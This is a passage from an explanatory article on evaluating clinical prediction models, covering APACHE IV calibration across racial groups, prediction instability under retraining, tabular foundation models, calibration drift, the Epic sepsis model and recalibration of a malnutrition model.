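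This is reasonable if the hospital uses the model only to decide whom to scan. It is a weakness if doctors also tell patients their risks, since one of the four patients given a 98% risk had no blockage. The companion paper proves that scores limited in this way are proper but not strictly proper. The true probabilities always achieve the best expected score, but so do predictions that differ from them only outside the range that affects decisions.

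### APACHE IV in African American and Caucasian patients

Flores and colleagues illustrate the method with APACHE IV, a scoring system that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying in hospital. They compared African American and Caucasian patients in the small public sample of eICU, a database of American intensive-care admissions. APACHE IV had a higher AUC and higher accuracy for African American patients, so judged by those two measures alone, it worked better for them.

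The averaged score gave the opposite result. Flores and colleagues first compared the groups at the same death rate, to separate the effect of their different death rates from differences in how well the model worked. Accuracy was lower for African American patients across the whole range. Their apparent advantage in accuracy came entirely from the difference in death rates.

To separate calibration from sharpness, they then recalibrated the model within each group and scored it again. The new score measures sharpness, which is how well the model would perform if its probabilities were corrected. The gap between the two scores is the loss due to miscalibration. APACHE IV was sharper for African American patients, but so badly miscalibrated for them that the loss outweighed the gain in sharpness. For Caucasian patients there was almost no miscalibration.

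Flores and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to support conclusions about the groups. About 10% of patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so 1,000 admissions would include about ten deaths among African American patients. The difference between the groups was well within the 95% confidence interval.

Recalibrating and testing on the same patients also exaggerates miscalibration, because the correction partly fits chance variation. This effect is larger in a small group, so it would make the model look worse calibrated for African American patients even if it were equally well calibrated for both groups. In the full database, Flores and colleagues found much better calibration and similar overall performance in the two groups, although calibration was still somewhat worse for African American patients.

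A larger study supports the direction of the finding but not its size. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested a closely related version, APACHE IVa, on 122,919 admissions from the full eICU database:

| Group | AUC | Actual deaths divided by predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.87 | 0.67 |
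| White patients | 0.86 | 0.76 |

APACHE IVa predicted about 49% too many deaths among Black patients and 32% too many among White patients. The AUCs did not show this. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the model may have become outdated as care improved, but that would not explain why the error was larger for Black patients. They warn that doctors who relied on such predictions might wrongly withhold or withdraw treatment.

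The large error for White patients seems to conflict with the good calibration Flores and colleagues report, possibly because the two studies measured different things. The ratio of deaths includes errors at every level of risk. The APACHE IV illustration uses accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally and so implies a threshold of 50%. Errors among the many patients with a low risk of death would then hardly affect the result.

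Comparing sharpness between groups also needs care, since APACHE IV may be sharper for one group simply because true risks vary more within it. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives examples in which half of the patients have the outcome and every predicted risk is exactly right. The expected Brier score is 0.25 if every patient's true risk is 50%, but zero if half the patients are certain to have the outcome and the others are certain not to. The bounded log score also depends on how much true risks vary, even when every prediction is exactly right.

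### When patients with the same outcome differ

The score covers robustness only to changes in prevalence, and it assumes label shift, meaning that ill patients have the same mix of characteristics everywhere, and so do healthy patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that this assumption often fails, because cases tend to be milder where a disease is less common, and milder cases are harder to detect. It cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that a test's sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence.

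They illustrate the consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing hospital patients who clearly had an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the others. If 10% of patients are infected, Bayes' rule then gives a 78% chance of infection after a positive result. But among ordinary patients the test detects only 72% of infections and correctly clears 92% of the others, so the true chance is 50%. A bounded log score based on the hospital study would therefore overestimate the test's performance at every prevalence in the range.

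Flores and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for diagnosis, where a disease causes the findings a model uses. They say that forecasting, where today's condition leads to a later outcome, often needs other methods. This makes their own example doubtful, because APACHE IV forecasts death from measurements taken on a patient's first day in intensive care. The heart-risk scores are forecasts too.

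The score also assumes that the hospital knows its current prevalence and corrects the predictions for it. If doctors used the original chest-pain model without this correction at every prevalence from 10% to 40%, its average net benefit would be 0.130 instead of 0.147. Prevalence can drift as referral patterns change, and any error in estimating it would reduce the benefit further.

### Faulty inputs and uncertain costs

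A model can score well at every prevalence and still fail when its inputs are noisy or another hospital measures them differently. With suitable recalibration, Eniolade's kidney-disease models would have scored almost perfectly on the Indian test patients for any range of prevalences, yet they failed in Boston. Correcting for prevalence could not have revealed the probable mix-up between urine and blood albumin.

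A hospital can partly fill this gap by altering the inputs in ways it expects them to change, such as flipping some questionnaire answers, and recalculating the score. The loss from these changes would be in the same units as the losses from poor ranking and miscalibration. The hospital would still need data from its own patients to discover changes it had not expected.

Finally, the hospital has to know the costs of errors, because the formula uses a single threshold. This is a restriction when clinicians disagree about the threshold, as they did for ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model. Flores and colleagues found that averaging over both costs and prevalence produces formulas that are difficult to compute and interpret. It is simpler to calculate the score at several thresholds. If the same model scores best at all of them, the hospital does not need exact costs. Otherwise, it has to decide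 how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm before it can choose a model.

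## Models that tie on accuracy: heart-attack data and simulated patients

Sometimes a hospital's candidate models score almost the same on average, however the hospital weights different errors. The hospital can then choose between them using another property, such as how little each patient's predicted risk changes when developers retrain the model.

### One hundred versions of each model

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments in heart-attack patients. Of these patients, 7% died within 30 days. Miller and Blume compared a logistic regression with 9 parameters and a neural network with 34,381. They also simulated patients so that they would know each one's true risk. Each simulated patient had five predictors, only three of which affected the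 outcome.

They trained every model 100 times under each of two conditions and always predicted risks for the same 10,000 test patients:

- **New patients:** each run used a different random sample of 500 or 5,000 training patients.
- **New seeds:** every run used the same training patients, and only the random choices made during training changed, such as a network's starting weights and the order in which it processed the patients.

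Their first measure, the prediction interval width, is the range of a patient's 100 predicted risks after removing the highest and lowest 2.5%. The second, the decision flip rate, is the share of all pairs of runs that disagree about whether the patient's risk exceeds the decision threshold. If k of the 100 runs put a patient above the threshold,

flip rate = k × (100 − k) / 4,950

where 4,950 is the number of pairs. The rate is zero if all the runs agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

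The table gives the interval widths for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

| Model | New patients, 500 | New seeds, 500 | New patients, 5,000 | New seeds, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact solver | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic training | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression with squares and interactions | 0.407 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
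| Network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

With a new set of 5,000 training patients for each run, all five models averaged 74.0% or 74.1% accuracy. Yet the larger network's predictions for the same patient spread over 15 percentage points, compared with 8 for the logistic regression with an exact solver. With 500 training patients, the spreads were 49 and 26 points.

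The models were less closely tied with 500 patients. Their log loss, an average penalty for wrong probabilities, ranged from 0.520 to 0.536, and they ranked in the same order on log loss as on interval width. Predictions that scatter around the true risk are wrong more often, so an average score partly reflects instability. With 5,000 patients, log loss ranged only from 0.517 to 0.520, and the two rankings no longer matched.

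In Miller and Blume's simulations, new seeds alone produced 28% of the larger network's spread with 500 patients and 60% with 5,000. More data reduced the instability from sampling much faster than the instability from training. Miller and Blume describe the instability from new seeds as comparable to that from new patients, which is an overstatement for small samples.

With 5,000 patients, logistic regression with stochastic training varied more between seeds than either network did, even though it is a simpler model. Logistic regression has a single best solution. An exact solver finds it every time, while stochastic training stops at a slightly different nearby point with each seed. A developer can therefore remove this variation by using an exact solver.

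### Which flips do harm

The decision threshold in the simulations was about 53%. Among patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the flip rate with 500 new training patients was 0.30 for logistic regression with an exact solver and 0.40 for the larger network. A rate of 0.40 means about 27 of 100 runs would classify a patient differently from the rest. Among patients with a true risk of 30% to 40%, the rates were 0.03 and 0.13.

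The second comparison matters more, even though the rates are lower, because a flip does a patient little harm unless the true risk is far from the threshold. The larger network produced about five times as many of these more harmful flips.

In the GUSTO-I data, the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression under every condition, but the variation was largest for high-risk patients. The decision threshold was about 7%, so a patient whose predicted risk moved between 20% and 40% would be above it in every run. Miller and Blume point out that such swings can still undermine a doctor's confidence in the estimate. Once a hospital has installed one version, however, the same patient gets the same predicted risk every time. If a patient's risk crosses the threshold between runs, another version that the hospital could equally well have received would have led to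 a different decision.

Riley and Collins (2023) used data from the same trial in an earlier paper, *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. They retrained models on resamples of the training patients and measured the average gap between the risks predicted by the original model and by the retrained ones. For a logistic regression trained on all 40,830 patients, the gap was 0.3 percentage points. With 300 patients it was 3 points, and someone with an original predicted risk of 50% could have a risk anywhere from 10% to 80% under the retrained models.

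Riley and Collins also trained random forests on 752 patients. With default settings the average gap was 4.7 points, but limiting the depth of the trees reduced it to 1.9, the same as for a penalised logistic regression. When they set aside 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest, the gap rose to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left for training. Recalibration can therefore make individual predictions less stable if it uses patients needed for training.

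### Stability as a tie-breaker

Miller and Blume conclude that when models are similarly accurate, individual-level stability should be a primary criterion for choosing between them. If the more flexible model performs clearly better, they advise weighing its gain in accuracy against its loss of consistency.

They count a model as "comparable" if its average loss on the test patients is within a tolerance ε of the best model's loss, but they give no value for ε. In the simulations with 500 new training patients, an ε of 0.005 would leave only the first two logistic regressions in the table, and 0.02 would leave all five models. The choice doesn't matter here, because logistic regression with stochastic training has both the lowest loss and the narrowest interval. In general, a larger ε lets a hospital give up more accuracy for a gain in stability, however small that gain is. The hospital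 doesn't have to decide how much accuracy each unit of stability is worth, but it still has to limit how much accuracy it will give up in total.

Statisticians have long used a similar rule, the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, so the tolerance depends on the uncertainty in the data. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces its use to 1984 work on decision trees, where it also made the trees more stable. But Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that tuning a model with this rule can damage its calibration. They recommend establishing adequate discrimination and calibration before considering stability.

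Their own data show that models with the same AUC can lead to different decisions about a patient. They trained five models on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 19% of whom had one. Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84 on the same patients. Doctors usually investigate further when the risk is at least 2%. For one patient, ridge regression (a penalised logistic regression) gave a risk of 2.8%, a neural network gave 1.2% and ordinary logistic regression gave 1.1%.

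That disagreement is close to the threshold and would matter little by itself, but the sensitivities and specificities that Yusufujiang and colleagues report imply a larger difference in usefulness:

| Model or policy | AUC | Clots found | Healthy patients cleared | Net benefit at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 98% | 31% | 0.173 |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 100% | 0% | 0.172 |
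| Neural network | 0.84 | 82% | 75% | 0.150 |
| Investigate everyone | – | 100% | 0% | 0.172 |

By these figures, using the network is worse than using no model. About 5% of the patients it placed below the 2% threshold had a clot, which is hard to reconcile with the good calibration that Yusufujiang and colleagues report for it. The network may have been miscalibrated at low risks, or its figures may come from a different threshold. Either way, a hospital should check that the models tie on net benefit at its own threshold before choosing between them on stability.

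A hospital also needs the developer's help to apply the rule, because it cannot retrain a commercial model without the training data and code. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* recommends that developers report instability alongside the usual measures and use it to improve their methods, for example by dropping a few predictors that make the predictions especially unstable.

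### Simulated patients with known risks

Repeated training shows how much predictions disagree, but not which are right. Real data record whether a patient had the event, but not the patient's true risk. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%, the number who have the event will usually fall between 12 and 28 by chance. A model that predicted 25% for all of them would therefore often look as well calibrated as one that predicted 20%. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true risks and so knows that the 25% prediction is exactly 5 percentage points too high.

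Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, used this approach to test TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2. All three are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks like TabPFN in ASD-Bench. TabPFN-3.5 is a newer version of TabPFN.

Ebrahim compared them with FLIC, a logistic regression that limits overfitting in small samples and makes the average predicted risk equal the observed event rate. The 48 main scenarios combined four relationships between predictors and risk, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and training samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. All models used the same simulated datasets. The main measure was the average gap between a patient's predicted risk and the average true risk of patients with similar predictions.

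Ebrahim publicly registered the analysis before the main simulation. A foundation model counted as better or worse than FLIC only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay beyond a fixed margin, and as equivalent if the whole interval lay within the margin. The margin was 0.01, or 0.003 at the 3% event rate.

| Calibration compared with FLIC | Better | Equivalent | Worse | Inconclusive |
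|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 2 |

The foundation models did better only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. In that setting, FLIC's predictions were far too spread out, with a typical calibration slope of 0.53 in one of the four scenarios. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's slope was still only 0.72 to 0.75, while TabPFN-3.5's was between 1.02 and 1.19. A slope above 1 means the predictions are slightly too close together, an error that never made a model harmful in the simulations by Van Calster and Vickers.

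TabICLv2 was worse than FLIC with 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, where its average predicted risk was about 2.4%. Much of the error seems to come from temperature scaling that its developers built in, with a constant of 0.9, which turns a risk of 3% into 2.1%. At a 10% event rate, changing the temperature to 1.0 raised the share of training samples that produced a weakly calibrated model from between 8% and 13% to between 62% and 71%. (Ebrahim's definition of weak calibration requires a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 and an average risk close to the truth.)

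In those same scenarios, TabICLv2 with its original temperature counted as equivalent to FLIC, although 74% to 76% of samples gave a weakly calibrated FLIC model. FLIC's calibration error was below 0.01, so TabICLv2's error could be twice as large and still fall within the equivalence margin. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even the true risks did not count as better than FLIC. A tie can therefore result from a wide margin rather than from similar models, and a tie-breaker would then be applied to models of quite different quality.

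Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random, with 4 to 30 predictors instead of the usual eight. The foundation models were better calibrated than FLIC by more than 0.01 in 25% to 38% of these scenarios, and never worse by that much. Their advantage came mostly in small samples with many predictors. This result favours the foundation models more than the article's title suggests, and under the protocol the random scenarios took precedence if the two sets disagreed.

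### Recalibrating and flagging

Ebrahim tested a rule for deciding when to correct a model:

1. Test whether the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. If the test rejects this, recalibrate both on 500 local patients.
2. Apply a second test, which compares observed and predicted events across risk groups. If it still finds miscalibration, flag the model as unrepaired.

Flags were usually correct, since between 86% and 88% of flagged models still had a calibration error above the permitted limit of 0.015 (0.0045 at the 3% event rate). But among models that failed the first test and received no flag after recalibration, only about half were adequately calibrated. A hospital could not have discovered this with real patients, because it would have had only the outcomes that the tests use.

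Recalibration could also do harm. With 100 local patients instead of 500, it raised TabPFN-3.5's error from 0.015 to 0.035 in one scenario. When the model already had 3,000 training patients from the same population, recalibrating on even 500 local patients made calibration worse for FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2. Recalibration was most useful when the population changed. In an exploratory analysis of a stroke trial, 80% of the British patients used for training died or became dependent on others, compared with 55% of patients elsewhere. No model handled this change well, but recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the calibration error of FLIC and the foundation models from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023.

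### What a tie leaves open

Retraining the same model shows only part of the disagreement between models with similar average scores. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the training sample, the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. Average AUCs stayed between 0.92 and 0.93.

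| Spread of each patient's risk, on average | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training sample varies | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Everything varies | – | 0.39 |

When everything varied, an average of 11% of the models trained on 10,000 patients disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above 10%, compared with 12% of the models trained on 400 patients. Two models can therefore each give stable predictions when retrained and still disagree with each other about many patients.

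Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness across the population is enough to justify a hospital using it, even if an equally useful model would treat different people. If two models have the same net benefit, switching between them changes who is treated but not the total good done. On this view, stability matters because doctors discuss individual risks with patients, and because a retrained version may reverse earlier advice. Those are sound reasons to choose the more stable of two models with equal net benefit, but weaker reasons to accept a lower net benefit.

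A more serious objection is that a stable model can be consistently wrong. For a single patient, the average squared error over many training runs has two parts:

average squared error = (average prediction − true risk)² + variance of the predictions

The interval width and the flip rate measure only the variation between runs. Suppose a heart-attack patient's true risk is 10% and the threshold is 7%. A rigid model leaves out a combination of symptoms that raises this patient's risk, and a flexible model includes it. If each model's predictions follow a bell curve, the results might be:

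| | Rigid model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 4% | 10% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1 point | 4 points |
| Runs above the threshold | 0.1% | 77% |
| Flip rate | 0.003 | 0.35 |
| Average squared error | 0.0037 | 0.0016 |

The tie-breaker would choose the rigid model, which almost never recommends treatment for a patient who needs it. Miller and Blume acknowledge that constrained models may be more biased. Requiring models to tie on average performance before applying the tie-breaker gives some protection, because a bias that affected many patients would raise the average loss, but it gives little protection to a small group of unusual patients.

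Overall calibration may not reveal such a bias either. In one of Ebrahim's four relationships, a predictor had a stronger effect in half of the patients, and FLIC could not represent this difference. FLIC still counted as equivalent to TabPFN-3.5 in these scenarios, except with 200 patients and a 3% event rate. The main measure tests moderate calibration, not strong calibration, so it does not detect errors that cancel out among patients with similar predictions. Recalibration cannot fix these errors, because it gives patients with the same prediction the same correction. A hospital should therefore check calibration in important subgroups before it uses stability to break the tie.

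## Models followed in hospitals: kidney injury, sepsis and malnutrition

A model that works well in a hospital at first may work less well later, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Researchers have followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and malnutrition over several years or in routine use. The kidney and malnutrition models ranked patients by risk fairly well but overestimated the risks, and a hospital can correct this overestimation with its own data. The first version of a widely used sepsis model ranked patients poorly, and its developer replaced it.

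### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied models that predict sudden loss of kidney function beginning during a hospital stay. They built seven regression and machine-learning models using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

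The models ranked patients as well at the end of the period as at the beginning, with AUCs of around 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues note in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over that time. If nothing else had changed, the correction for label shift would multiply everyone's odds by 0.79, so a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 8%.

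Patients were older by the end, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. Such changes can raise a model's predictions while actual risk falls, as happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction for patients in Great Britain and Ireland rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By then it predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred, yet its AUC showed no systematic decline.

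The random forest and the neural network drifted least. Their overestimation of risk stayed small and stable, while the regression models' overestimation grew. Davis and colleagues linked the overestimation mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between model types to changes in how strongly each predictor related to the outcome.

Regression models do not always drift more. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, also covers models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Among these, a penalised logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest. The kidney results also complicate choosing a model by its stability under retraining. Miller and Blume's neural networks were less stable than logistic regression when retrained, but the kidney study's neural network held its calibration better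 over time.

### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released a model that warns doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Bellibatlu's RISED paper describes a 2021 outside validation on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model had an AUC of 0.63. It caught 33% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. Alerts for a random 18% of hospitalizations would have caught about 18% of cases.

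*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculates a pooled AUC of 0.65 from 922,754 patients, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites.

The model may never have ranked patients as well as Epic's figures suggested. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible reasons, including the use of antibiotics as a predictor. A model that relies on antibiotic orders partly detects infections that doctors have already begun to treat.

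Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, while the second combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital system's own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC in all four systems, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

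They then found the score at which the new version would catch 60% of the cases in each system:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Cases excluded because the model had no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

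A hospital therefore cannot copy another's threshold. A threshold score of 37 is right for Emory, but at Michigan the model would identify fewer than 60% of cases with it.

The scores run from 0 to 100, but doctors should not read them as percentage chances of sepsis. Every patient flagged at MetroHealth had scored at least 35, yet only 20% of them developed sepsis. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so some patients cross the threshold because of a brief fluctuation, which may explain part of the gap.

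The 60% leaves out the cases in the last column. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If they had counted these patients as missed, the share of cases caught would have been 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. However, an early warning could have done little for people who had sepsis within an hour of arriving.

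False alarms also remain common. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

It is unclear from the comparison why the new version ranks patients better, because Epic changed the type of model and the training labels and added local training, and all four systems used the locally trained version. The alerts may also have inflated the measured accuracy, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small.

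In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still had the old one.

### A malnutrition model at Mount Sinai

The Mount Sinai health system in New York uses a random forest called MUST-Plus to decide which inpatients a dietitian should assess for malnutrition. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, compared its predictions with the dietitians' findings at five hospitals. They recalibrated the model on about 50,000 patients from 2021 and 2022 and tested the result on 17,278 patients from 2023, about 23% of whom were malnourished.

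The AUC was 0.81, but the model greatly overestimated risk. With a calibration intercept of −1.17 and a slope of 1.37, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 24%. The table gives the same calculation for each group, along with the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

| Patients | Actual risk at a predicted 50% | Average gap before recalibration | Average gap after |
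|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Black | 26% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| White | 24% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Men | 29% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Women | 18% | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The model ranked Black and White patients about equally well, and its calibration differed only slightly between them, but much more between men and women. A single correction for everyone would turn a predicted 50% into 24% for both sexes, which is too high for women and too low for men. Since the error almost disappeared in both, Liou and colleagues seem to have corrected each sex separately. Separate corrections can also change how patients are ranked, because a man and a woman with the same original score end up with different predicted risks.

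Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate but arguably made the referrals worse. The share of malnourished patients whom the model flagged fell from 75% to 35%, while the share of well-nourished patients whom it correctly left unflagged rose from 74% to 93%. Per 1,000 patients, the recalibrated model would miss about 93 more cases and spare about 146 people an unnecessary assessment. This trade is an improvement only if a missed case is less than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment.

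The cause is the threshold. If it was 50%, the old model in effect referred patients whose actual risk was at least 24%, while the recalibrated model referred only those whose actual risk was at least 50%. Lowering the threshold to 24% after recalibration would select roughly the same patients as before. Liou and colleagues expected a lower threshold to find more cases but did not test one.

Their reported fall in Brier score from 0.26 to 0.21 needs cautious interpretation. Predicting the average risk of 23% for everyone would score 0.18, and a model with such small calibration errors could hardly do worse than that. They label the scores "rescaled" in one table, so these may not be ordinary Brier scores.

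The study also cannot show when the model began to overestimate risk. Liou and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed since the model was developed, but the study has no calibration results from the model's first months in use, so the model may have overestimated risk from the start.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Platt scaling and similar methods are monotone, meaning that they never give a patient with a higher score a lower risk than a patient with a lower score. In the chest-pain example, patient 8 is healthy but has a higher predicted risk than patient 7, who is ill. A monotone correction can change both risks, and some methods can make them equal, but none can give patient 7 the higher one.

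An example from lung surgery illustrates the possible repairs, from the mildest to the most thorough. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updates a model of heart and lung complications for Chinese patients in three ways:

| Repair | What changes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.694 |
| New intercept | everyone's odds fall by about half | 0.695 |
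| New intercept and slope | every coefficient is also 1.34 times as large | 0.695 |
| Refitting | each coefficient takes a new value | 0.703 |

The first two repairs cannot change how the model ranks patients by risk, so the difference of 0.001 is presumably due to rounding. Refitting can change the ranking, but the 95% confidence interval for the refitted model's AUC runs from 0.644 to 0.762, so there is no good evidence that refitting helped. Refitting also reversed the effect of open-chest surgery, which raised the predicted risk in the original model and lowered it in the refitted one. This reversal may reflect a real difference between hospitals or only noise.

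*Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, recommends recalibrating a model if it still ranks patients well, and estimating new coefficients if the predictors relate differently to the outcome in the new population. More thorough updates need more data because they involve estimating more parameters.

Recalibration would have done little to improve the first Epic model. If 7% of hospitalizations in the 2021 validation involved sepsis, patients with an alert had a risk of about 13% and those without one had a risk of about 6%. Recalibration could make the predicted risks match those figures, but it could not move the missed cases into the group with alerts. Recalibrating Eniolade's kidney-disease models, which ranked 97 Boston patients no better than chance, could at best have given every patient roughly the average risk.

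### Choosing a model built on similar patients

A hospital that cannot recalibrate can look for a model whose developers worked with similar patients. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tested this idea on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at each of six hospitals to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, and tested them at the others. These are the five groups of patients who had surgery without chemotherapy:

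| Hospital | Patients | Free of recurrence at five years |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 157 | 22% |
| Yokohama | 117 | 24% |
| Rotterdam | 1,058 | 25% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 225 | 54% |
| Graz | 165 | 62% |

The models trained at Johns Hopkins had an average calibration error below 0.10 in Yokohama and Rotterdam but nearly 0.35 in Graz. A developer who had tested them only in the first two cities could have concluded that they worked everywhere.

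Bertsimas and colleagues propose choosing the model from the hospital whose five-year recurrence-free rate is closest to one's own. In all five groups, that model had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error. The rank correlation between the gap in rates and the calibration error was 0.80, and 0.74 among patients who also had chemotherapy. A more elaborate comparison that included tumour size and other predictors did no better (correlations of 0.61 and 0.74). Each correlation comes from 20 pairings of the same five hospitals, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest.

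Much of this relationship follows arithmetically from differences in outcome rates. The recurrence-free rates at Johns Hopkins and Graz differ by 40 percentage points, which is enough to explain an error of 35 points. A hospital that knows its own five-year rate could remove much of the error by shifting a model's intercept until the average prediction matches that rate. The hospital needs only current patients' predictors and a reliable overall rate, so this may be possible even when full recalibration is not. Choosing a similar hospital's model still makes sense if the relationships between predictors and outcome also differ between hospitals.

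Good calibration did not guarantee a useful model. At the Cleveland Clinic, the Graz model had the best calibration and net benefit of the four outside models, but it was hardly better than giving everyone chemotherapy. Its predicted risks ran only from about 20% to 45%, so using it would mean treating everyone at any threshold below that range and no one at any threshold above it. The Yokohama and Rotterdam models predicted a wider range of risks for patients at Johns Hopkins, from about 30% to 90%, and were better than treating everyone or treating no one over a meaningful range of thresholds.

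Developers can also make a model less specific to one hospital. In training, Bertsimas and colleagues gave more weight to patients whose risk levels were more common in published studies than at the training hospital. For most training hospitals, this improved average calibration at other hospitals, and it barely changed the ranking of patients. Calibration improved most for models that were badly calibrated without the weighting.

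Even so, a model's performance in a new setting is hard to predict, particularly its calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe tests of a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new group, the AUC would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87, but actual deaths could range from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

### How much local data, and how long the wait

The same paper repeats a rule of thumb that testing a model takes at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. A calibration curve needs at least 200 in each group. Correcting only the intercept is less demanding. If n patients have an average risk of p, the standard error of the correction, in log odds, is roughly

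1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With a rare outcome, the standard error of the log odds is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 100 cases, the 95% margin on the odds is about 20%, and with 25 cases it is nearly 50%. The fall in kidney injury among the veterans changed the odds by 21%, so a hospital with 100 cases could only just distinguish it from chance. A margin of 10% requires about 400 cases, or 6,500 admissions at a rate of 6.2%. Correcting the calibration slope as well requires more data. In Ebrahim's simulations, recalibrating on 100 patients sometimes made a model worse.

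The wait depends on how common the outcome is and how soon it appears. At the rates in these studies, 200 cases would take:

| Outcome and place | Patients needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Malnutrition, five Mount Sinai hospitals | about 860 | two weeks |
| Sepsis, Michigan | about 4,900 | two and a half weeks |
| Sepsis, MetroHealth | about 11,200 | six weeks |

Kidney injury, sepsis and malnutrition outcomes are known by the end of a hospital stay. For cancer recurrence, the hospital has to wait five years after the last operation, so the complete data describe treatment that is at least five years old. The hospital may also have too few patients. Of the five surgery-only groups, only Rotterdam's has at least 200 patients with a recurrence and 200 without, while Johns Hopkins has about 34 without one.

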